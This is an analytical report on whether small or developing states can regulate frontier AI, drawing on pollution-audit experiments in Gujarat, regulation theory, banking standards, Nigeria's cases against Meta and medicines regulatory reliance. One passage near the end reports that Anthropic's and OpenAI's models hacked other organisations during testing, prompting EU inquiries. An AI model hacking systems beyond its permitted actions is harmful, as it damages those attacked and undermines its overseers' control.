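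The audit scheme's written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The Board didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

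Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the auditors' incentives. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and they assigned about half of them at random to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
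- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they reported only 7 percent of readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

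Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

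The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, as expected under the deterrence condition. The Board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over. A truthful audit was therefore a serious risk for a very dirty plant and fairly harmless for one slightly over the limit.

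The experiment tested four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But it suggests that a regulator gains little by requiring audits if companies choose and pay the auditors. This is a concern for Illinois's frontier AI bill and Nigeria's digital economy bill, which both rely on outside auditors. Duflo and colleagues think a market with a few well-known auditors might do better, because each has a reputation to protect, but they cite recent American financial history as a warning against relying on reputation.

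The second experiment tested something closer to hiring more staff. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Board to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They also assigned the extra visits at random within that group. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, each plant in the group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Teams of an engineer and a scientist carried out the inspections.

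Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the Board already knew roughly which plants to inspect. When its officials could choose, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the data to simulate other policies and estimated that an inspection the Board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the Board had poor information about emissions and could reduce pollution further with better monitoring.

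The experiment added inspections but took away officials' choice of where to use them. Extra inspectors who can follow up on suspicions should achieve more, but those sent to visit every plant in turn may change very little. Stricter limits would probably have done even less, because India's were already strict and the Board rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants only slightly over them.

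Gujarat's Board also had more power than a typical new AI authority will have. In the year before the audit study, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. Better information helped because the Board was already willing to act on it.

### The best rule depends on what the regulator lacks

An official who can choose which plants to inspect can take a bribe to skip one. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont worked on problems like this. His *Regulation and Development* criticises economists for building their theory of regulation without considering how developing countries differ. Estache and Wren-Lewis (2009) extended his work in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries*, and Wren-Lewis (2010) explains the model in detail in *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*.

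The model is about a monopoly, such as an electricity company, whose cost per unit is

underlying cost − effort to save money

The government can see a company's total cost but not the underlying cost and effort that determine it. A company with low underlying costs can therefore pretend they are high, make little effort and keep the difference. The regulator tries to discover the underlying cost but succeeds only some of the time.

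The government can pay the company in two main ways. Under a price cap, the company gets a fixed price and keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong incentive to be efficient. Under cost reimbursement, the government covers much of what the company spends, so the company has less reason to save but also makes less profit from hiding its true costs.

If the regulator has limited capacity, a price cap works better than reimbursing a company's costs, because the government needs to know less about those costs. But a cap lets a company with low costs make large hidden profits, and it may bribe the regulator to keep them hidden. Suppose, for example, that hiding them is worth $10 million to the company, and the regulator could keep 60 cents of every dollar in bribes. The government would have to offer the regulator a $6 million reward to be sure of an honest report. Where bribery is this easy,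 the government does better to reimburse more of the costs, which leaves the company less to gain from hiding its profits.

The case for reimbursement is also stronger when investors can't trust the government to keep its promises. Politicians are tempted to break a contract once a company is visibly making large profits from it. In Latin America between 1985 and 2000, governments and companies renegotiated more than 40 percent of infrastructure concessions outside telecoms, mostly at the government's request.

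The three weaknesses also call for different kinds of agency.

| What the state lacks | Payment rule the theory favours | Agency design it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Price cap | One agency that pools scarce experts |
| Accountability | More cost reimbursement | Several agencies that collect the same information, so that bribing one is not enough |
| Commitment | More cost reimbursement | An independent regulator, or powers split between several bodies |

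A state with all three weaknesses gets contradictory advice, and its drafters have to decide which problem is worst. Wren-Lewis therefore rejects the idea of a universal best practice. His study of 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American countries suggests that creating an independent regulator may make companies more efficient where the regulator is well governed, but less efficient where it isn't.

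In 2000, Mali adopted a standard model recommended by international experts for its water and electricity company. It privatised the company, planned to set prices high enough to cover costs, and assigned an independent regulator to oversee the contract. Many Malians couldn't afford the higher prices, so the government had to pay subsidies. That drew politicians into constant negotiations and undermined the regulator's independence. A major renegotiation in 2005 failed, and the foreign operator soon left.

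Frontier AI rules don't set prices, so the theory applies only by analogy. But the regulator's problem is similar, because a developer knows far more about its model than any official does. Laffont advised developing countries to base network access charges on broad categories, partly because complicated calculations give officials too much discretion. A compute threshold likewise leaves officials little discretion to sell, but if they can decide whether a model's risks are "acceptable", a favorable decision could be very valuable to a company.

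### The Basel banking rules

Bank supervisors in poorer countries have already had to handle complex standards that richer countries wrote. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors mainly from large economies, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its first standard, from 1988, was fairly simple. The second, from 2004, let banks estimate their own risks with statistical models if their supervisor approved, so supervisors needed staff who could judge the models. A third set followed the 2008 financial crisis. Countries outside the Committee have no legal duty to adopt any of them.

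Many developing countries adopted international banking rules. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by the Oxford political economist Emily Jones, examines eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Politicians often wanted to impress foreign investors, banks planning to expand abroad wanted to reassure supervisors there, and officials cared about their standing among their foreign peers. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also encouraged adoption in some countries. None of these motives depended on whether the rules suited local banks, most of which made simple loans.

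Regulators generally adopted the simpler parts of the newer banking standards and left out the parts that let banks use their own risk models. This was probably sensible, since they had few staff who could check those models. In other places, enforcement fell short of the written rules. "For the English to See", Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira's chapter on Angola, takes its title from a Portuguese expression for things people do for show. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out and used its own banks to direct credit, mostly avoided the newer standards.

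Even a rule that nobody enforces takes up staff time. Someone has to draft the local version, train colleagues and answer questions from the IMF, and in a small central bank that person may also be one of the few who can tell whether a local bank is hiding bad loans. Jones warns that complex standards can draw supervisors away from this more basic work. The lost supervision is hard to measure because nobody records the inspections that didn't take place. It adds to the damage that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock expect when an organisation takes on tasks it is too weak to perform.

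An AI authority with a dozen officials would face the same choice. While its only machine-learning specialist reviewed a foreign developer's risk assessment, nobody with that training would be looking at the software in local banks and hospitals.

### Starting with persuasion

Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, thinks weak regulators can save staff time by not punishing every violation. In *responsive regulation*, which he developed with the American law professor Ian Ayres, officials first talk to the company and agree on how it will fix the problem. They move to warnings and fines only if that fails, and revoke the company's licence as a last resort. If the company starts to cooperate, they ease off.

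A regulator with few staff that tries to punish every offender will punish them all weakly, and hardened offenders will learn how much they can get away with. If companies believe that resistance will lead to a severe penalty, most will agree to fix problems early, with little effort from the state. Officials then have time to deal with the few that refuse.

Braithwaite discusses the problems this approach has in poor countries. The regulator must be able to impose the severe penalty, which is expensive. Badly paid officials who regularly hold friendly talks with companies are also easier to corrupt. And a flexible approach takes more skill to enforce than a fixed rule. He suggests that a factory inspector in a weak state may be able to check that a dangerous machine has a guard, but is less likely to have the analytical support to assess a "safety case", a company's own plan for keeping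 its workers safe. Assessing a frontier developer's safety framework is much more like assessing a safety case than checking for a machine guard.

Skilled staff can be worth the money. Braithwaite reports that Australia could recover about a billion dollars in avoided tax for every million it spent on enforcement against multinationals that shift profits abroad. Developing countries might want the same returns but have too few highly educated tax officials to get them.

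In a later summary, *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite says that poor countries struggle to escalate enforcement against powerful corporations. He proposes that regulators bring in allies instead of relying on their own penalties. If a company ignores the regulator, the regulator turns to campaign groups, professional bodies, journalists or foreign agencies, and adds more if the company still resists. He and Peter Drahos had found that global accounting firms did more to regulate accounting standards in developing economies than the countries' own securities regulators. The idea is plausible, but the 2005 paper proposes it without testing whether it works. Allies also have their own priorities, and campaign groups in poor countries are usually fewer and have less money.

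Braithwaite also proposes paying insiders. Under *qui tam* laws, a whistleblower can bring a case against a company and keep a share of the penalty, which Braithwaite puts at 25 percent. After revising its law in 1986, the United States recovered more than $12 billion from such cases over false claims on the government. England relied heavily on similar prosecutions in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when the state was weak, but people abused them so often that they fell out of use.

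### Do these findings apply to frontier AI?

All of this evidence is indirect. The main reason for optimism is that frontier rules cover so few developers. A regulator with ten officials and, say, fifteen companies to oversee shouldn't fall into the loop that overwhelmed the inspectors responsible for 1,000 firms, because it can learn a lot about each company.

But one frontier case may take as much work as hundreds of ordinary ones, and the probability of a sanction has several parts. The regulator has to notice the violation, prove it and collect the fine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small state has a one-in-ten chance of noticing that a developer skipped a dangerous-capability test. It then has an even chance of proving this and an even chance of collecting the money:

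0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent

If skipping the test saves the developer $1 million, the fine would have to be more than $40 million to deter it. The maximum fine in Kenya's AI bill was about $39,000, which at these odds is an expected penalty of less than $1,000. Even if the developer were sure to be fined, $39,000 would be far too little to deter it. A fine based on worldwide turnover could make up for the low odds of being fined, but only if the state has enough leverage over a foreign company to collect it.

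Hiring more officials would mainly improve the first two odds, and only if they had the right skills and access. Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's work by going to the same chimney or drain, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants by a standard method. An official in Nairobi can't repeat a developer's test unless the developer grants access to the model, and specialists still disagree about what such tests should measure.

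The audit reform would also be hard to copy because it relied on a local supply of auditors whom the researchers could assign at random, and on independent colleges that could check their work. Frontier AI has too few qualified evaluators for that. A small state could still ask who chose and paid a developer's evaluator and whether anyone had repeated the evaluation. Those questions take little technical knowledge, and the Gujarat results suggest that the answers are very useful for judging how far to trust the evaluator's report.

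Choosing where to look would also be difficult. The Board's officials had visited many of their plants before and had some idea which were dirtiest, but a new AI authority would have no past inspections to draw on. Insiders could tell it where to look, but a reward of a quarter of Kenya's maximum fine would be less than $10,000, and an engineer in San Francisco is unlikely to risk a career for that.

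A small regulator is almost certain to detect a missing safety framework, because anyone can check from outside whether one has been published, but it has almost no chance of finding out whether a company follows its framework. A developer that responded only to the risk of a penalty would therefore publish on time and save money on the testing, much as Gujarat's plants used to buy audits for less than the cost of taking the measurements.

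## Can a small state make a foreign AI developer comply?

Raising the fine in a law like Kenya's AI bill would help only if the state could collect it. Schwab and colleagues point out that governments without a domestic frontier developer face models made by foreign companies they can't license or tax. To make one of these companies comply, a state needs legal authority over it, someone to serve papers on, evidence, a way to collect the penalty and, as a last resort, a credible threat to block the product.

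### From statute to payment

Legal authority is the easiest of these to get, because a parliament can claim it by passing a law. The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere if people in the EU use the output of their systems, as Almada (2025) notes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* Kenya could put the same rule in its own law, but few states can make foreign companies obey such a rule. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call these few states "regulatory oligarchs" in *Global AI Governance*.

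To bring a case against a foreign developer, a state must also be able to serve it with legal papers. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell there. A small state can easily copy this requirement, but a developer that ignores the rest of the law may ignore it too. Officials then have to serve the papers through diplomatic channels or foreign courts.

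Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs and its engineers' memories, and a Kenyan official has no right to search an office in San Francisco. The United States had a milder version of this problem when Microsoft refused to give the FBI emails that it stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which lets investigators with a warrant demand data from American companies wherever they keep it. This works because American courts have jurisdiction over those companies. A small state could instead put the burden of proof on the developer by banning the sale of any model without a test report, although the developer would still write the report.

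Collecting a fine is harder still. American courts generally won't enforce another country's penalties, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines. The state therefore has to collect from assets within its own borders, such as a subsidiary's bank account or payments that local customers owe the developer. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that companies with large physical assets in a country are exposed to its police and courts, while companies that supply a digital service from abroad can avoid its rules much more cheaply.

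A government's last resort is to block the product. Governments have had trouble keeping out foreign gambling sites, and blocking an AI developer would also hurt local businesses. If Kenya cut off the developer's servers, the Nairobi bank's loan-screening software would stop working. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), neither the government nor the developer can stop people who have downloaded them from running the model.

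### When leaving is cheaper

Even if a state can collect fines, the developer may prefer to leave. In this invented example, a developer makes $3 million a year in sales in a small state and keeps $1.2 million after paying for the computing and support its customers use. The state orders it to run a special set of safety tests that would cost $2 million a year. The fine for refusing is $4 million, and the state has a one-in-ten chance of collecting it in any year.

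| Developer's choice | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | $1.2 million − $2 million = −$0.8 million |
| Ignore the law | $1.2 million − (0.1 × $4 million) = $0.8 million |
| Leave | $0 |

The developer does best by ignoring the law. If the state raises the fine to $20 million, ignoring the law costs $2 million a year on average, so the developer leaves the country. No fine would make the developer run the tests, because they cost more than the country is worth to it.

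Now suppose the state accepts the report the developer has already written for the EU, and sending it and answering questions costs $100,000 a year. Complying leaves the developer with $1.1 million, so it complies even if the fine stays at its original level. A state with a market a hundred times larger could insist on its own tests. The developer would still keep $118 million after paying for them, and a big enough fine would make complying its best choice.

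The example leaves out precedent. A developer that runs special tests for one small state can expect requests from others, so it has a reason to refuse even when it could afford the first set. The example also leaves out the customers a rival would gain if the developer left. Companies sometimes accept that loss. Lancieri and colleagues report that Google and Meta have withdrawn services from Russia, China, Spain, Australia and Canada because of local rules, and several of those are rich markets.

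### Nigeria against Meta

Nigeria has tested some of this in competition and data protection cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These cases apply to frontier AI only by analogy. Nigeria is also a much bigger market than most low-capacity states, and the practices at issue affected more than 60 million people there.

Three Nigerian agencies together demanded nearly $290 million from Meta, and press accounts often combine the cases. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission imposed a penalty of $220 million. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission separately ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million. The advertising regulator demanded the remaining $37 million or so.

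The competition authority's own statement, FCCPC (2025), dates its order to 19 July 2024, after a 38-month investigation run jointly with the data commission. The shared investigation probably explains some of the confusion. *Client Alert ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order* (2024), a summary by the law firm Templars, lists violations including unauthorised transfers of Nigerians' data, discrimination, and tying and bundling, in which a company makes customers take one thing to get another. Meta and WhatsApp appealed, arguing among other things that building a consent mechanism for every piece of user data was neither feasible nor cost-effective, according to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*.

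On 25 April 2025 a specialist tribunal upheld the penalty and nearly all of the order, striking out one part that lacked a sufficient legal basis. It gave the companies 60 days to pay the penalty and $35,000 in investigation costs. WhatsApp said it would seek a stay and appeal, according to the Nigerian business site Nairametrics. Two months after the deadline, all three services were still running, and neither side would say whether Meta had paid (Techpoint Africa, *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*, 2025).

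The data commission began its own case in September 2023 and issued its orders on 18 February 2025. Meta asked the Federal High Court to suspend them, but the judge refused, so in March the company filed a full challenge. On 3 October, the day the court was due to rule, the two sides announced they wanted to settle. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and the court adopted it as its judgment four days later.

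The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies and compared the settlement with the original orders, in an article that allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

| Subject | Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $32.8 million "remedial fee" | Only the commission's legal fees |
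| Targeted advertising | Get express and specific consent at once | Rely on an appropriate lawful basis |
| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the commission approves | Have safeguards |
| Data on people who don't use Meta | Stop collecting it from users | Not specifically mentioned |
| Impact assessment | Assess effects on human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's existing requirements |
| Public education | Add an icon linking to videos on data misuse | Not mentioned |

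The commission also gave up the right to start new proceedings over the same matters, though it can still act on future violations. Babalola, a Nigerian lawyer who read the judgment, thinks the most worrying part is that it set aside the orders, because this discards a 58-page decision and limits what victims can claim.

Reports conflict on whether Meta paid the full $32.8 million fee. PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* describes Meta as paying all of it, which doesn't match the terms that Premium Times read. The commission denied that it had waived the fee. In BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue*, the commission's spokesperson describes a reduced penalty, part of which Meta paid to the government while the rest took the form of joint projects. The commission hasn't disclosed the amount, and outsiders can't easily check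 a payment that isn't in the written agreement. An association of data privacy lawyers has threatened to sue, arguing that the commission had no authority to bargain the fee away.

During this dispute, Meta warned in court papers reported in May 2025 that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to reduce the risk of enforcement. The competition authority called this "a calculated move" to turn the public against its decision, and complained that Meta had never threatened other countries in this way (Nairametrics, *FCCPC reacts to Meta's threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine*, 2025). Many reports therefore tied the threat to the $220 million penalty.

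Meta's warning that Facebook could be shut in Nigeria was more likely about the data commission's case than the competition case. Premium Times links it to the data commission's case, and in the statement quoted in Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns*, the company objects to that commission's decision. The warning also left out WhatsApp, as Semafor noticed, although WhatsApp was a party to the competition case.

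Neither side took its most damaging option. Meta stayed in Nigeria, and the government didn't block Meta's services, though its 2021 ban on Twitter had shown that it was willing to block a large platform. The settlement mostly dropped demands that would have required Meta to build something for Nigeria alone, much as the worked example would predict.

Little seems to have changed for Nigerian users. Meta ran privacy awareness campaigns on Facebook with the commission in January and February 2026, and the two are translating the data protection act into local languages. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times that there was no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treats Nigerians' data. Ndatse said their privacy notices and consent options belong to a global system shaped by stricter rules in places like Europe.

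### Would European rules arrive anyway?

If Nigerians already get some privacy protection from rules written for Europeans, a small state might hope for the same from European AI rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose theory this is, gives five conditions for companies to apply EU rules worldwide. Almada lists them:

- The EU market is big enough that companies want to be in it.
- The EU has the capacity to write its rules and impose them.
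- Its rules are stricter than other countries' rules, so a product that meets them will probably be legal elsewhere.
- Demand is inelastic, so customers don't disappear when regulation makes the product dearer or worse.
- The product is indivisible, meaning that a company can't make a separate version for other markets, or wouldn't find it worthwhile.

For example, after the EU required USB-C charging, Apple adopted it for iPhones worldwide, starting with the iPhone 15, although it could have kept its own connector outside Europe.

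In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied these conditions to the proposed AI Act. They thought the EU's market, capacity and strictness were all favourable, and that demand for some AI products was fairly inelastic. Divisibility varied, because when a company has to change something fundamental early in development, selling the European version everywhere may cost less than maintaining two sets of technology. They expected companies to do this for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

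European rules therefore probably won't make the Nairobi bank's loan-screening software fairer, but they might have more effect on the underlying model. Even before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers of such models might build them to meet EU requirements, so that their customers' products would comply by default.

Almada is more doubtful. The EU's limited powers over fundamental rights may have left the Act less strict than laws elsewhere, in which case complying with it won't satisfy those laws. Companies that find the rules burdensome may also lobby against them abroad or sell a different product there.

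The dispute has since narrowed to divisibility, meaning whether a company can comply in one market without changing what it does elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Christoph argues that AI compliance is much more divisible than data protection was. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Running two tiers costs little, because the expensive part is the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself to reduce a risk, but only if the EU specifies what it wants early enough.

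Iradukunda took a different view in 2025, arguing that the EU's Code of Practice becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it. The Code's safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

Both positions accept that a change to the model reaches every market, but they disagree about how often the Code will force such a change. If a developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, users in Nairobi get the same refusals as users in Paris. If it relies instead on a filter that screens requests on its servers, it could turn the filter off outside Europe, although it would save little by doing so. Better security against theft of the model protects everyone. But the confidential report to the AI Office doesn't help a Kenyan official who can't obtain it.

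Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for safety measures, and Christoph's seems stronger for information. Both arguments are about incentives, though, and a direct test would compare how the same model behaves in Europe and in a country without such rules. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, and then neither argument would help a small state without its own rules.

### Enforcing rules at the point of use

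A state that can't enforce its rules against a foreign developer can still enforce them against local organisations that use the developer's models. Hacker and colleagues call countries without frontier developers "deployer states" and think they have more power than they may realise. A government can enforce fines against a local bank or hospital without cooperation from abroad. Businesses that follow the rules want their competitors to follow them too. The regulator may even be able to hire the staff it needs, because frontier developers don't compete as hard for people who understand applications.

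These advantages depend on having many companies that deploy AI. Hacker and colleagues advise states to prevent concentration in that market before anything else. In a small country where one bank or phone company dominates, that company may be nearly as hard to discipline as a foreign platform. Nigeria and Kenya had power over digital lenders partly because there were many of them and each was easy to exclude.

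Rules at the point of use can't deal with every danger either. The Nairobi bank can't stop somebody else from asking the underlying model about nerve agents. For risks like these, Hacker and colleagues want deployer states to act together through the bodies that write international technical standards. Most of these bodies give each country's standards organisation one vote, and the discussions are technical, so a small state may have more influence there than it would by passing a law with worldwide reach. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the recognised standards is presumed to comply. A state could also share a regulator with others.

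The plan has two weaknesses. A vote is of little use to a state that has no one qualified to use it, and the standards matter to developers mainly because the EU can keep non-compliant products out of its market. Hacker and colleagues admit that other countries would struggle to form a coalition as strong as the EU.

Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI policy whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that even the EU has this leverage. Leicht's case has three parts:

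- The AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers.
- International agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.
- Earlier EU technology rules spread abroad while few politicians were paying attention, and that is no longer true of AI.

Leicht concludes that regulating frontier developers from abroad was always marginal and is now counterproductive. Countries without a frontier developer already get AI's disruption but few of its profits, and acting alone could leave them on a "permanent periphery". Leicht recommends that they work on how people use AI.

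Much of this agrees with Hacker and colleagues, who also start from deployment. The disagreement is about whether to try to influence developers as well. The delays support Leicht on the EU's application-level rules, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and it used them within weeks. "Counterproductive" is also a stronger claim than "marginal". A small state risks very little by asking a developer for a copy of its European report, but may lose the product if it demands its own tests. Schwab and colleagues think it isn't yet possible to tell from the published record whether Leicht is right, because trackers of AI law list a country's documents but seldom record whom they bind.

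### Trade pressure from Washington

A small state also has to consider the developer's home government. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, which threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In a social media post that August, he threatened extra tariffs and limits on buying American chips for countries that kept digital rules he considered discriminatory.

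Some governments gave way. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Malaysia promised in its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. The EU made a vaguer commitment, agreeing with the United States in an August 2025 joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers".

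These concessions mostly concern taxes, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety rules. But President Trump later addressed AI directly, telling foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that its "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

A tariff can cost more than the state could gain from enforcement. Suppose a country sells $500 million of clothing a year to the United States. An extra 10 percent tariff would add $50 million to the cost of those goods, more than twelve times the $4 million fine in the earlier example. The clothing industry would have a strong reason to lobby the country's government to leave the developer alone.

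Chatham House, a London think tank, sees similar caution in the EU, which is shifting its focus from safety towards competitiveness partly because it fears an American backlash. It reports that many governments in the Global South care more about access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power than about writing their own rules. A threat to restrict chips directly targets that access.

### How far the EU has got

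The EU has leverage over foreign AI developers that small states lack, but its enforcement is still at an early stage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models hacked other organisations during testing, and by mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Any finding or fine is therefore some way off.

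Nigeria got further in its proceedings against Meta than the European Commission has with either AI developer. Nigeria's data commission completed an investigation, issued detailed orders and set a fee before it gave most of them up. The European Commission is less likely to face a credible threat of withdrawal, because both companies would lose far more by leaving Europe than Meta would have lost by leaving Nigeria. Its bigger problem may be the Act's exemption for testing before release, which could leave it with no violation to pursue, however much leverage it has.

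## Can a state rely on another regulator's safety checks?

A state that can't make a foreign developer run safety tests may still be able to use the results of tests that a stronger regulator required. Medicines regulators in poorer countries have worked this way for years. Officials in Zambia, for example, read a better-staffed authority's conclusions about a new HIV drug instead of repeating the clinical trials, and then decide whether to let the drug into the country.

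Regulators use the term *regulatory reliance* for drawing on another regulator's safety checks. Suppose the EU's AI Office has reviewed a model, and Kenya must decide whether its hospitals may use it. Under reliance, Kenyan officials read the Office's assessment, give it weight and make their own decision. Under *recognition*, Kenyan law would accept the EU's decision automatically. Under *pooling*, Kenya and its neighbours would review the model together or set up a joint regulator. Kenya could also copy the EU's decision without checking anything itself, including the EU's reasons and whether its hospitals would get the same model.

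The World Health Organization (WHO) places these arrangements on a scale from fully independent decisions to mutual recognition. A regulator that relies on another "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its decisions, according to WHO's *Covid-19 vaccines* safety manual. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to spend the time they save on work no foreign authority can do for them, such as watching for side effects and overseeing local distributors.

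### How one assessment serves many countries

WHO started its collaborative registration procedure in 2013. The steps below combine the accounts in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* and *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2023).

1. A trusted authority, or WHO's own prequalification team, assesses the drug and inspects the factory.
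2. The manufacturer sends the same technical data to each smaller authority where it wants to sell the drug.
3. Everyone involved signs confidentiality agreements, and the smaller authorities receive the detailed assessment and inspection reports.
4. Their officials check that the product is the same one, and review anything specific to their country, such as whether the drug stays stable in the local climate.
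5. They aim to finish the review within 90 days.

By December 2025, 69 national authorities and the Caribbean Community had joined the main scheme for medicines and vaccines, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The scheme had produced 1,712 registrations in total, including 198 in 2025. In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days, while Zimbabwe took 18.

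The system also needs a way to tell which authorities deserve trust. WHO grades national regulators from level 1, where only some elements of a regulatory system exist, through level 3, a stable system that works well, to level 4, an advanced system that keeps improving (Health Policy Watch, *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made “More Transparent” In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities*). WHO (2025) counted seven level 3 authorities in its African region, up from two in 2018. The region does not include Egypt, which is also at level 3. In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth country on the continent to reach that level (WHO, *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, 2026). WHO keeps a separate list of authorities that others can rely on, which had 41 entries at the end of 2025.

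### How much time reliance saves

Some of the best data come from South Africa, whose medicines regulator opened in 2018 with a backlog of about 16,000 applications from its predecessor. In 2017, the predecessor had taken a median of 1,141 days to approve a product. The new regulator cleared the backlog by the end of 2022, partly by relying on foreign assessments. Danks and colleagues, some of whom work there, compared approvals that relied on foreign assessments with those that did not. The first three rows of the table show their medians. The last two come from *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*, which describes a 19-country pilot of a shared file for a new use of a cancer drug.

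| Decision | With reliance | Full or standard review |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, new medicine, whole process | 446 days | 619 days |
| South Africa, new medicine, clinical part | 230 days | 329 days |
| South Africa, generic, manufacturing part | 122 days | 272 days |
| Oman, new use of a cancer drug | 1 week | 8 months |
| Nigeria, the same new use | 7 months | 3 months |

Reliance explains only part of South Africa's improvement. Even new medicines that went through a full review took 619 days, far less than the old median, because the backlog project also had more money, more assessors and a better tracking system. The comparison probably also overstates the effect of reliance, because big multinationals were more likely to supply a complete set of foreign reports, and their applications might have moved faster anyway.

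The agency also had trouble getting the reports. Only 20 to 30 percent of applications qualified for the shorter route. Companies signed more than 130 letters allowing the agency to ask foreign regulators directly for their assessments, but those regulators sent fewer than five unredacted reports. Nearly all the others came from the companies themselves.

In 37 of 50 cases, the South African reviewers' label differed from the foreign one on who shouldn't take the drug, usually by adding warnings. Danks and colleagues think this may reflect distrust of the foreign regulator, or real concerns about South African patients. Reopening such questions takes time, but a regulator that never reopened any would in practice be using recognition.

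Faster approval doesn't prove that patients are safer. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 medicines that WHO had prequalified failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that it had not. WHO's approval is evidently a useful signal, although the manufacturers that applied for it may have been better to begin with. The survey didn't test whether the countries relying on WHO made good decisions.

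### Pooling reviewers

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia founded ZaZiBoNa in 2013 because they all had long backlogs, high staff turnover and few specialists. According to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020), a company sends the same file to at least two member countries. One country writes the first review, another writes a second, and WHO checks the quality of both. Assessors from all the members discuss the file at a quarterly meeting and make a recommendation. Each country then makes its own decision, so no government gives up its fees or its authority.

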